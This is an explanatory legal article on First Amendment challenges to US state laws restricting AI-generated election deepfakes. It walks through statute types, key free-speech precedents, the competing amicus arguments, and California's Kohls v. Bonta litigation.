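# First Amendment challenges to US state election deepfake laws before the 2026 midterms

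## What do state election deepfake laws forbid, and how does a speaker challenge one?

US state election deepfake laws restrict deepfakes of political candidates. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made or altered with AI or other digital tools, of a person saying or doing something they did not. A few states forbid such material in the run-up to an election. Most allow it if it is labeled, and California also tried to make online platforms take it down. Speakers and platforms have challenged these laws in federal court in California, Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana, mainly under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech.

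California and Texas passed the first of these laws in 2019, and most other states that have one followed in 2024 or later, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Fewer states joined them in 2026 than in 2024. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a bill-by-bill list from a consumer-advocacy group that favours such laws, shows that Maine, Tennessee and Vermont enacted theirs in March 2026, Maryland in May and Louisiana in June. Both parties supported the bills in every state that passed one.

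By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws. Five days before the vote, Higginbotham (2026), in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri*, counted four states that ban certain deepfakes in political ads, 27 more that require some disclosure, and 19 with no rules. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks state bills, also counted 31 but listed only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas as having bans, while MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* adds Oregon. The 31 include California and Hawaii, where federal judges had already permanently blocked the laws, so Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) put the number in effect that August at 29.

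No federal statute specifically covered these ads. Congress's first deepfake law, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate images published without consent. Older federal rules can still apply to some deepfakes. After thousands of New Hampshire voters got robocalls in January 2024 in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them to stay home, the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million under its rules on faked caller ID (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*). Those rules concern telephone calls, so fake videos on television or social media were left to the states.

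### Bans, labels and platform duties

A ban makes it illegal to distribute a covered deepfake, even if it is labelled, and usually applies only for a set period before an election. Texas's ban covers the 30 days before an election. Minnesota's covered 90 days when it was first enacted in 2023, according to the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024). Maryland's applies all year.

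Disclaimer requirements, by far the most common type of law, let a deepfake circulate as long as it carries a notice. California's AB 2355, for example, requires political committees to print "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Montana's SB 25 is also a disclaimer requirement. Its sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, said of a deepfake that the law "doesn't prohibit that from going up", KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* reported.

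Platform duties apply to the company that hosts the material, regardless of who made it. California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Such a duty faces an obstacle in Section 230, the 1996 federal provision under which online platforms are not treated as publishers of what their users post. The other laws mostly avoid this obstacle.

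Some statutes combine a ban with a disclaimer requirement. Hawaii's Act 191 was written as a ban but exempted content with a prominent disclaimer, so in practice it was a disclaimer requirement. California's AB 2839 banned deceptive election content and allowed satire only if it was labelled as manipulated. Some related laws are not specifically about elections. Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide for advertisers, lists states such as Montana and Virginia where people hold something like a property right in their own face and voice. A candidate there could sue over an imitation much as a company sues over its trademark.

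### One fake confession, element by element

Suppose that on 13 October 2026, three weeks before the election, an activist posts an entirely AI-generated video of a state senate candidate. In the video, she tells a friend that a road contractor paid her $20,000 for a vote. The real candidate took no money and gave no permission for the video, which has no AI label. Whether the activist has broken the law depends on several elements, which states combine differently.

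Most statutes cover only material realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the events took place. That includes the parked-car video but not a puppet show or cartoon with the same script. Some laws also depend on the medium or the office at stake. Texas's ban covers only video, so it would not apply to the same confession as an audio clip. Louisiana's label rule for campaign ads does not cover fakes of candidates for federal office, such as a congressional candidate.

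Liability can also depend on what the speaker knew. The activist knows the deepfake is false because she made it, but a supporter who forwards it may not. Maryland's ban applies only to people who act knowingly or recklessly, and recklessness roughly means seeing a serious risk that the material is fake and going ahead anyway. MultiState notes that some other states penalise distributors who should have known, so the supporter could be liable there for carelessness.

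Harm is the element that varies most. Texas requires the maker to intend both to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result. Minnesota requires an intent to injure the candidate or influence the election. Hawaii's law depended on effects instead, covering media that posed a "risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. California's AB 2655 similarly covered content "reasonably likely" to do such harm, in the words of MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The activist probably meets both kinds of test. A comedian who posted the same clip as a joke would have a good answer to the Texas test but a poor one to Hawaii's, because a joke can damage a reputation without anyone meaning to deceive.

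Maryland's law is harder to classify. It requires an intent, such as influencing a voting decision, and also actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but it does not define that harm. The Kansas Press Association article notes that misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically establish a violation, so even this video might not violate the law.

The activist's video, posted three weeks before polling day, falls inside every time window in force that autumn. If the activist had posted it 70 days before the election, a law with the common 90-day window would still have applied, but Texas's 30-day ban would not, and neither would Montana's law where its 60-day window governs. The California and Hawaii laws that courts later blocked had the longest windows. California's AB 2839 applied from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it, and Hawaii's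 Act 191 applied from February to November of every even-numbered year.

Minnesota's ban applies only if the person depicted did not consent, so a candidate may clone her own voice for an advertisement. In the example, nobody asked the candidate for her consent.

Whether the missing label matters depends on the type of law. In a disclaimer state, omitting it is the offence, and including it would have made the video lawful under that statute despite the false accusation, though not necessarily under defamation law. In Maryland, Minnesota or Texas, the label would have made no difference. States that require a label differ on how much it must contain. Some prescribe exact words and font sizes. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to record the disclosure, the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time it was made.

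Most states let news broadcasters show a deepfake in genuine reporting, according to Wiley Rein, though often only if they warn that its authenticity is in doubt. A local station could therefore report on the fake confession and play part of it. Many statutes also exempt satire, and many exempt platforms.

Penalties for a violation range from a court order to prison. In most states the candidate can sue whoever paid for or sponsored the ad to have it taken down. AB 2839 let almost any recipient sue, whereas in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. The maximum penalty in Maryland is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. In Louisiana, leaving a required warning off an ad that damages a reputation or deceives voters can bring up to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. In Minnesota, a first offence can bring up to 90 days and $1,000, and a second within five years can bring up to five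 years and $10,000.

### How a challenge runs

With penalties like these, a speaker who doubts that a law is constitutional may not want to test it by breaking it. The speaker can instead bring a pre-enforcement suit, which is filed before the plaintiff has faced prosecution or a penalty. The plaintiff files a complaint in a federal district court, normally against the officials who would enforce the law, such as the state attorney general. *Kohls v. Bonta*, the first California case, illustrates the whole process. Christopher Kohls makes satirical political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", and one of them used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. His lawyers sued minutes after Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on 17 September 2024, according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* case page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

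To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, meaning an actual or threatened injury. Before any enforcement, that generally requires a plan to say something the law arguably forbids and a credible threat that the state will enforce it. An activist with a finished video has a decent claim to standing, but merely disliking the statute is not enough. In December 2025, a judge ruled that X Corp., the company behind the social network X, lacked standing for one of its claims against Minnesota's law, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. The company amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state was again asking the judge to dismiss it for lack of standing, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

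The plaintiff also chooses how much of the law to attack. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is invalid when applied to their own speech, and a win may leave the law in force for everyone else. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is invalid in general. In free-speech cases, that means showing that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which requires evidence about all the people and material it covers. The Supreme Court insisted on this analysis in 2024, when it sent two disputes over Texas and Florida social media laws back to the lower courts. One was still being litigated two years later, as Masnick (2026) describes on the technology site Techdirt.

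Because an election may pass before a trial ends, most plaintiffs immediately ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case continues. The judge considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether they would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, how the hardships to each side compare, and whether an injunction would serve the public interest. Kohls got his injunction on 2 October 2024, fifteen days after suing. In Montana, the plaintiffs sued on 6 May 2026, asked for an injunction on 17 July and got one on 16 September, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, but the order protects only them.

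Arguments about whether a challenger is likely to win usually start with whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A statute that covers fake videos of candidates but not of film stars can be challenged on that ground. Viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech less favourably because of the opinion it expresses, is worse for the state. A law that covers only depictions that harm a candidate punishes a fake video of her confessing to bribery but not an equally fake video of her pulling a child out of a river.

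A content-based law normally has to survive strict scrutiny. The state must show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts no more speech than necessary and no less restrictive means would work. Much of the dispute is over whether counter-speech, such as a rebuttal or a fact-check, would serve that interest well enough.

Speakers also often object that a law is vague or that it compels speech. A vague law is too unclear to tell people what it forbids. Challengers make this objection to undefined words like "harm", relying on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. They object to compelled speech, a legal duty to say something, when a law requires a label in the state's own wording. The Montana plaintiffs raised all of these objections, as their lawyers explain in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government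 and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*.

After the preliminary stage, both sides gather evidence. Either may ask for summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, which is available when there is no genuine dispute over any fact that matters. If the plaintiff wins, the court can issue a permanent injunction, which stops enforcement unless a court later reverses or changes it. *Kohls v. Bonta* did not reach this point until August 2025, eleven months after the complaint and long after the 2024 election, so only the preliminary order affected that election.

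The loser can appeal to a regional federal court of appeals, which is the Ninth Circuit for California, Hawaii and Montana and the Eighth for Minnesota. A party denied a preliminary injunction can appeal that denial without waiting for the case to end. Minnesota state representative Mary Franson, who sued alongside Kohls there, did so and lost in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). An appeal can also delay other people's cases. While Franson's was pending, the district court paused X Corp.'s constitutional claims against the same statute, as Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported. Unlike a district judge's ruling, which does not bind other judges, a published appeals court decision binds every federal district court in its region.

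Satirists and platforms brought most of the challenges. The Babylon Bee, a conservative Christian satire site, sued in California and Hawaii, and the video platform Rumble joined the California litigation. The Montana plaintiffs are a political committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel.

| State | Statute | Type | Plaintiffs | Latest ruling | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
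| California | AB 2839 (2024) | Ban within a set period; satire allowed with a label | Christopher Kohls, the Babylon Bee, X Corp., Rumble and others | Summary judgment for the plaintiffs, with a permanent injunction | 29 August 2025 | Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute |
| California | AB 2655 (2024) | Platform duty | Kohls, the Babylon Bee, X Corp., Rumble and others | Summary judgment for the plaintiffs; the state appealed | 5 August 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
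| Hawaii | Act 191 (2024) | Disclaimer requirement, worded as a ban | The Babylon Bee, Dawn O'Brien | Summary judgment for the plaintiffs, with a permanent injunction | 30 January 2026 | The Washington Times |
| Minnesota | Section 609.771 (2023) | Ban within a set period | Kohls, Mary Franson | Eighth Circuit upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction | 9 February 2026 | Bloomberg Law |
| Minnesota | Section 609.771 (2023) | Ban within a set period | X Corp. | No standing for the Section 230 claim; amended complaint followed | 2 December 2025 | MediaPost |
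| Montana | SB 25 (2025) | Disclaimer requirement | Accountability in State Government, Dan Bartel | Preliminary injunction, for the plaintiffs only | 16 September 2026 | AI Challenge Watch |

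## Does the First Amendment protect a fabricated video of a candidate?

In many cases it does, because the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements, even those the speaker knows to be false. To punish a deepfake, a state must therefore show more than fabrication, usually a specific harm such as damage to someone's reputation. Both sides in the deepfake cases rely on *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision about a man who lied about receiving a medal.

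### The medal case

Xavier Alvarez, a water district official, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made it a federal crime to lie about having a military decoration, with up to a year in prison if the lie concerned the highest honours. The Supreme Court struck the Act down 6–3, but the six justices did not agree on the reasons.

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four justices. Falsity alone is not enough to remove First Amendment protection, according to Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Kennedy applied strict scrutiny and accepted that the government had a compelling interest in the integrity of the Medal of Honor. But he thought the government could protect that interest by publishing a database of the real recipients, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*. Anyone could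 then expose an impostor, and nobody would need to go to prison. He also feared that a government able to punish this lie could list other subjects on which lying was a crime.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, voted to strike down the Act under intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test that weighs the damage a law does to speech against what the law achieves. They suggested that a narrower version might be constitutional, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*. Breyer observed that nearly all valid laws against lying are limited in some way, such as by requiring proof that the lie caused a particular harm. He was more doubtful about laws against political lies, writing that a lie told in a campaign is more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous because the prosecution could itself swing the election.

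A deepfake law is more likely to survive under Breyer's test than under Kennedy's. When no opinion has the support of five justices, lower courts generally follow the narrowest ground for the result, and states have argued that Breyer's opinion provides that ground.

Breyer's approach still protects many deliberate lies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *When Are Lies Constitutionally Protected* points out that five justices (Breyer, Kagan and the three dissenters) thought the Constitution often protects even knowing falsehoods about subjects like history, religion and social science. They worried about letting the state decide what is true. Much campaign argument raises the same concern, since a prosecutor should not decide whether a tax bill "hurts families." Whether a candidate spoke certain words on camera is a narrower question, and in that respect a deepfake resembles the medal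 lie more than a distorted account of history.

### Lies a state can punish

Defamation is the category closest to a hostile deepfake. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an elected city commissioner in Alabama sued the newspaper over a paid advertisement that supported the civil rights movement and got some facts wrong. Alabama's libel rules required the newspaper to prove that its factual claims were true in every detail. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule because people who argue freely about public affairs will inevitably make mistakes, and fear of liability would keep them quiet. Public officials can now win damages only if the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this standard "actual malice", although it does not require spite. It also applies to public figures, including candidates.

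The justices drew on the history of the Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious writings against the government. Although defendants could avoid conviction by proving that what they wrote was true, the Court described a broad consensus that the Act was inconsistent with the First Amendment. A state therefore cannot defend a deepfake law merely by pointing out that it applies only to false material.

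Actual malice is easier to prove against the maker of a deepfake than against a person who forwards it. But defamation also requires damage to reputation. A fake video of a candidate endorsing her opponent's tax plan might lose her thousands of votes without defaming her, and many deepfake statutes would cover it.

States can also punish perjury, impersonating a government officer, and fraud, which means deceiving others to get money or something else of value. Since *Alvarez*, two federal appeals courts have upheld the federal ban on impersonating officers, one of them under strict scrutiny, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, filed in April 2025 in support of California's AB 2839. The Supreme Court has said it has no doubt that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. A deepfake of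 an election official announcing the wrong polling day would probably be such a message.

How far the list extends is disputed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rereading Alvarez* argues that it is long and still open, noting that federal law already forbids lies in applications for visas, passports and government benefits. Those laws protect the working of government, and states say laws that protect elections do too. But a false visa application goes to an official who has to decide on it, while a campaign video goes to voters, whose right to hear and judge political speech is the main thing the First Amendment protects.

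Parody is outside all these categories because it makes no factual claim that anyone should believe. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a fake liqueur advertisement in which the minister Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print told readers not to take it seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the page as describing actual events, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that award without dissent. The justices ruled that a public figure who sues over such a publication must prove that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice, because otherwise a jury could punish any cartoonist it found outrageous.

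The decision rested on the jury's finding that the page was not believable, rather than on the small print. A deepfake can look and sound exactly like its subject, so a satirist has to rely on the script, the context or a label to make the joke clear. States like to quote the same opinion's statement that falsehoods damage reputations in a way that counter-speech cannot easily repair.

### Two older laws against campaign lies

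Long before deepfakes, a number of states prohibited lying in election campaigns. After *Alvarez*, two federal appeals courts struck down such laws.

Minnesota's law covered paid advertisements and campaign material that made knowingly or recklessly false claims about the effect of a ballot question. Anyone could file a complaint with a state office, which could impose a penalty of up to $5,000, and a prosecutor could then bring criminal charges. Two groups that campaigned against school-funding measures sued. The state's lawyers argued that *Alvarez* required only Breyer's lenient test. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), Judge Beam rejected that argument for a three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit. He reasoned that Alvarez's lie was not political speech and that the Supreme Court's other decisions require strict scrutiny for laws that restrict political speech.

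The Minnesota law failed that test in several ways. Officials argued from common sense that false advertisements influence voters, but the judges wanted evidence that the problem was real and that the law would directly help solve it. The complaint process also burdened people who had done nothing wrong. In a dispute over a $25.6 million school bond, a citizens' group challenged seventeen statements by the bond's opponents. A judge dismissed fourteen of the complaints at the outset, and a panel dismissed the other three after a month-long process. The law also left obvious gaps. A newspaper could legally print a falsehood in an editorial, while a local group that printed the same words in an advertisement would break the law.

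Minnesota also argued that counter-speech comes too late when a lie appears in the last days of a campaign. Beam answered that the law would also come too late, because no court could review a complaint filed just before an election until after the vote. The accusation, however, would make the news immediately and hurt the speaker, even if the speaker had told the truth. Opponents could therefore use the law to mislead voters.

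In March 2015, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Arneson v. 281 Care Committee*. The decision binds the federal district judges in Minnesota, where Kohls and X Corp. brought their deepfake cases, but those judges have some room to distinguish it. The case concerned claims about ballot questions, and Minnesota's ban on false statements about candidates was not at issue. The appeals court also assumed, without deciding, that the state had a compelling interest.

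Ohio's law did cover candidates. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, accused Congressman Steven Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had supported the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, and a panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law. The group sued, and in 2016 the Sixth Circuit struck the law down in *Susan List, et al v. Steven Driehaus, et al*, in an opinion by Chief Judge Cole. That decision binds federal district judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

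Unlike Beam, Cole held that protecting elections from fraud is a compelling state interest. He still ruled against Ohio because its law was not narrowly tailored. He found five faults in the tailoring, some of which deepfake laws share.

| Fault in Ohio's law | How deepfake laws compare |
|---|---|
| Proceedings might not finish before the election | Most prosecutions would also finish too late, though a court order to take a video down can come sooner |
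| Anyone could complain, and nobody screened out frivolous complaints before a hearing | California's AB 2839 let almost any recipient sue; only the state can enforce Maryland's law |
| It covered trivial lies, even about a candidate's shoe size | Many statutes require intent to influence the election or a likelihood of harm, which excludes some trivial fakes |
| It covered messengers, such as a billboard company | Many statutes exempt platforms, but some penalise people who carelessly share a deepfake |
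| It restricted too much speech and still left serious harm unaddressed | A deepfake law does not cover the same lie in a leaflet or text message |

Ohio's experience supported the concern about complaints. Between 2001 and 2010 the commission found violations in 90 cases, according to figures from the state's own attorney general that Beam quoted. It dismissed 260 others for lack of probable cause, 112 because the complainant withdrew or gave up, and 48 after a hearing. The attorney general noted that complainants usually gave up after the election, which suggests that many wanted a damaging headline more than a ruling.

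### Why a deepfake might be different

The states' best argument that these precedents should not decide the deepfake cases is that a deepfake is fake evidence as well as a false claim. Voters who read that a congressman supported taxpayer-funded abortion know that an opponent is making an accusation, and they can discount it. In a fabricated video, the congressman himself appears to admit it, which seems to give sceptical voters the proof they would otherwise demand.

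Much of EPIC's brief supports the idea of "fake evidence", though it does not use the term. It emphasises that AB 2839 covered only material that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record of speech or conduct. In *Alvarez*, a list of medal recipients could expose the lie. EPIC argues that deepfakes have no equivalent check because nobody keeps a record of everything a candidate has said, and a government database of such records would be legally suspect and impossible to build. A viewer who looks for confirmation elsewhere may find only more fakes.

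The group's second argument is that a deepfake takes the candidate's identity. People can already sue someone who uses their name or likeness for personal benefit, even if that benefit isn't money. EPIC cites two political cases. In 1924 a Washington court stopped a party from falsely implying that a candidate had endorsed it, and in 1941 an Oregon court held a business liable for signing a man's name to a letter urging a veto. Both cases predate *Sullivan*, and in each the person whose name was used sued. EPIC concedes that AB 2839 went further than the traditional rule by letting other people sue. It also compares deepfakes of officials to the impersonation of government officers, but that comparison does not help a candidate who holds no office.

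The third argument is about timing. Courts often trace their preference for counter-speech to a 1927 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that more speech is the remedy "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. EPIC contends that there often isn't enough time. In October 2024, one post of a fake video showing someone destroying Pennsylvania ballots drew hundreds of thousands of views within hours. EPIC also cites a 2018 study of Twitter, which found that users were 70% more likely to retweet falsehoods than the truth and that falsehoods reached 1,500 people six times faster. EPIC argues that recommendation algorithms make the problem worse because people who saw the fake may never see the correction. The Twitter study measured how news stories spread, so it shows that corrections can lag behind but not that deepfakes change votes.

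Voters who believe a fake video also have rights as listeners. The legal scholar Vincent Blasi suggests that the people Alvarez misled might have had a First Amendment interest of their own. A state could argue that its deepfake law protects that interest. Beam probably would not have been persuaded, because he thought citizens, not the government, should judge what is false in politics.

### The reply from free-speech groups

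The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and TechFreedom, a technology think tank, set out the opposing view in March 2026. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) concerns AB 2655, California's platform law, and does not respond to EPIC directly, but most of its First Amendment arguments would also apply to a ban that applies to speakers.

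FIRE and TechFreedom argue that a new medium does not call for new rules. They write that people feared the printing press, the telegraph, radio and television would each corrupt politics, and that the Supreme Court has said basic free-speech principles do not change with the technology. They also doubt that shielding voters from false speech is a legitimate aim at all, so they disagree with Cole about the state's interest.

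Their stronger objection is about evidence. Under strict scrutiny the state has to prove that the problem exists, and they argue that California offered only predictions about what deepfakes could do. They cite several reviews that found little effect on elections, including one of 78 election deepfakes. The reviews all date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not cover the 2026 campaigns. But the burden of proof is still on the state, and EPIC did not identify an election that a deepfake had changed.

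FIRE and TechFreedom also give examples of harmless or even truthful speech that AB 2655 would have suppressed. In March 2026, Senate Republicans released an attack ad in which a deepfake of the Texas politician James Talarico spoke his own words. If a candidate really wrote the words, the two groups argue, a video of him speaking them is substantially true. This is a serious problem for the fake-evidence argument, because a fake recording may still give voters accurate information about the candidate's views. A state could respond that tone and setting also influence voters, because a sentence typed years ago can sound much worse when a simulated candidate says it with a smirk. But a law that covers every realistic imitation does not distinguish between videos that change how the words come across and videos that don't.

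Some of the other examples have little to do with elections. A neighbour might post a fake video about a property dispute with a candidate, or someone might share one in a small online group. AB 2655 could have applied to either, even four months before the vote.

On counter-speech, the two groups argue that the internet spreads corrections as widely and quickly as lies, and that growing public awareness already helps people detect and refute deepfakes quickly. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the Twitter study. The second is more plausible for a famous candidate, whose videos all attract journalists, than for a state senate candidate with few volunteers and no local newspaper. Beam heard a similar objection about outmatched opponents in the Minnesota case and did not think it was enough to save the law.

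### A labelled parody and a last-minute confession

In one hypothetical AI video, the state senate candidate from the earlier example stands on a pickup truck and auctions her votes to road contractors, with the word "parody" on the screen throughout. The First Amendment protects this video under *Hustler* because no reasonable viewer would think the auction took place. The video offends the candidate and uses her face without permission, but *Hustler* magazine also used Falwell's name and picture. A state therefore cannot ban a video only because it uses someone's identity without permission; the video must also be deceptive.

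EPIC does not really contest this case. Its brief defends AB 2839 against a facial challenge and takes no position on whether California could apply the law to the plaintiffs' own videos. The disagreement begins when the satirist leaves out the label, or someone crops it out and reposts the clip. Some viewers will believe almost anything, so the result then depends on what a reasonable person would understand. The later rulings on disclaimers address whether a state can require the label at all, which is a question of compelled speech.

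Suppose the activist posts her realistic fake confession at 9 p.m. on 2 November 2026, the night before the election. The video accuses the candidate of a crime, and the activist knows the accusation is false. The candidate can sue her for defamation and should be able to prove actual malice. The First Amendment would not protect the activist from paying damages, but the candidate would receive them long after the election.

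The states' case for a special law is strongest when a fabricated video appears the night before an election. The candidate has only a few hours to respond, mostly while voters are asleep, and she can only deny it. Brandeis's condition that there be time for discussion is hard to meet. Even the authorities that FIRE and TechFreedom cite leave some room for such a law. The two groups contrast AB 2655's four-month window with the Supreme Court's remark, in a case about anonymous leaflets, that the opportunity for reply is limited on the eve of an election.

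Minnesota would still have to answer Beam's point that a prosecution, like a rebuttal, would come too late. Its best response is that a penalty can deter the activist from posting the video even if no court could act before the polls open. Proving that a video is synthetic is also easier than deciding whether a vote for a health care law was a vote for abortion funding, so an honest speaker has less reason to fear a mistaken prosecution. But the state would still have to produce evidence that the threat of punishment works and that fake recordings are more harmful than other last-minute lies. A deepfake law also would not apply if the activist instead texted voters a written claim that the candidate took the bribe.

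Even if a state can punish the fake confession, a court may still strike down its statute, because a facial challenge requires the court to consider the Talarico advertisement, the neighbour's video and everything else the statute covers. EPIC argues that the challengers to AB 2839 had not shown enough unconstitutional applications to invalidate the whole law. A state could improve its statute's chances by covering only damaging, realistic fakes released in the last days of a campaign by people who know they are fake. Most of those videos would already be defamatory, so the new law would mainly add faster court orders and criminal penalties.

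## Why did a federal court strike down California's ban?

John A. Mendez, a federal district judge in Sacramento, ruled against AB 2839 twice, provisionally in October 2024 and in a final ruling in August 2025. He agreed with California that deepfakes can damage elections and that the state has a compelling interest in preventing this. But he found that AB 2839 covered a great deal of protected speech and that California had not shown that milder measures would fail.

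### The Harris parody

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a video called "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. It combined real recordings of Harris, then vice president and a candidate for president, with an AI imitation of her voice describing herself as "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day, and his post got more than 100 million views.

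Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". He promised to sign a bill within weeks, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) from Alliance Defending Freedom, the legal group that represents the Bee. On 17 September he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. He then posted that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California", according to X Corp.'s appeal brief (2026). Kohls sued the same day.

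AB 2839 was older than the Harris video, although Mendez later wrote that the legislature had enacted it in response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes. Its author introduced it on 15 February 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024), and the Assembly first passed it on 22 May by 59 votes to 4, according to the news site Tech Policy Press.

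The video may still have influenced the final text, which both houses passed in late August. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say that legislators, working with Newsom's office, removed an exemption for satire and added a labelling requirement. If their account is right, the change weakened the law in court, because the labelling requirement gave Mendez a separate reason to rule against it.

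### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 was much stricter than California's existing law on deepfakes of candidates. That law applied for 60 days before an election, allowed labeled deepfakes, and let the depicted candidate sue.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) made it illegal to "with malice, knowingly distribute an advertisement or other election communication" containing certain materially deceptive content. Malice meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. An "election communication" could be any public message about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the vote count, including an ordinary social media post.

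Materially deceptive content meant audio or visual media that someone intentionally created or altered digitally so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Minor edits, such as changing the brightness or removing background noise, did not count. The content also had to show one of four subjects and be "reasonably likely" to have a particular effect.

| What the content showed | Likely effect | When the ban applied |
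|---|---|---|
| A candidate doing or saying something they did not | Harm to a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | From 120 days before an election |
| An elected official, in connection with a California election | The same harm to a candidate, or falsely undermining confidence in an election result | From 120 days before an election |
| An elections official, in connection with a California election | Falsely undermining confidence in an election result | From 120 days before an election to 60 days after |
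| A voting machine, ballot, voting site or other election equipment | Falsely undermining confidence in an election result | From 120 days before an election to 60 days after |

The law's 60-day period after an election did not apply to deepfakes of candidates, but its 120-day period before "any election in California" covered much of an election year. In 2026, the June primary and November general election alone would have put deepfakes of candidates under the ban from early February to early November, except for about a month in early summer.

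The statute set no fine or prison term and relied on lawsuits for enforcement. A candidate or committee taking part in the election could sue, as could an elections official or any "recipient" of the content. Recipients included anyone who "views, hears, or otherwise perceives" it, so anyone who watched a prohibited video could in principle have sued its maker. Plaintiffs could seek damages and an order to stop distribution, and the loser would pay the winner's legal fees. Plaintiffs had to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

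California's law allowed satire only with a label. A satirical video had to show the words "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" throughout, in letters "no smaller than the largest font size of other text" on the screen. For audio, a speaker had to read the disclosure at the beginning and end, and every two minutes in longer recordings. Candidates who made deepfakes of themselves had to follow the same rules, but with a shorter label.

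### The preliminary injunction

AB 2839 took effect as soon as Newsom signed it, seven weeks before the presidential election, when the 120-day window was already open. Mendez decided Kohls's request for a preliminary injunction on the written arguments alone and granted it on 2 October 2024 in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024).

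California argued that the law dealt with knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, which *Alvarez* allows states to punish. Mendez answered that the law did not require actual harm, only content "reasonably likely" to cause it, and that the harm could be to a candidate's "electoral prospects", which defamation law does not protect. He thought the provisions on confidence in elections were just as broad. Someone who posted rough AI-generated figures for voter turnout, for example, might be liable for undermining confidence in the result.

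Mendez also wrote that *Sullivan* protects even deliberate lies about the government. This argument was weaker. *Sullivan* bars the government from suing over criticism of itself, but it lets an individual official recover damages for a knowing lie, and AB 2839's main provision covered lies that harm individual candidates. He did not repeat the argument in 2025.

On narrow tailoring, Mendez called most of AB 2839 "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and found that counter-speech would restrict less speech than a ban. People whose reputations suffered could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. He suggested that a narrow enough labelling requirement might be constitutional. AB 2839's requirement was not narrow, because the required text would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video.

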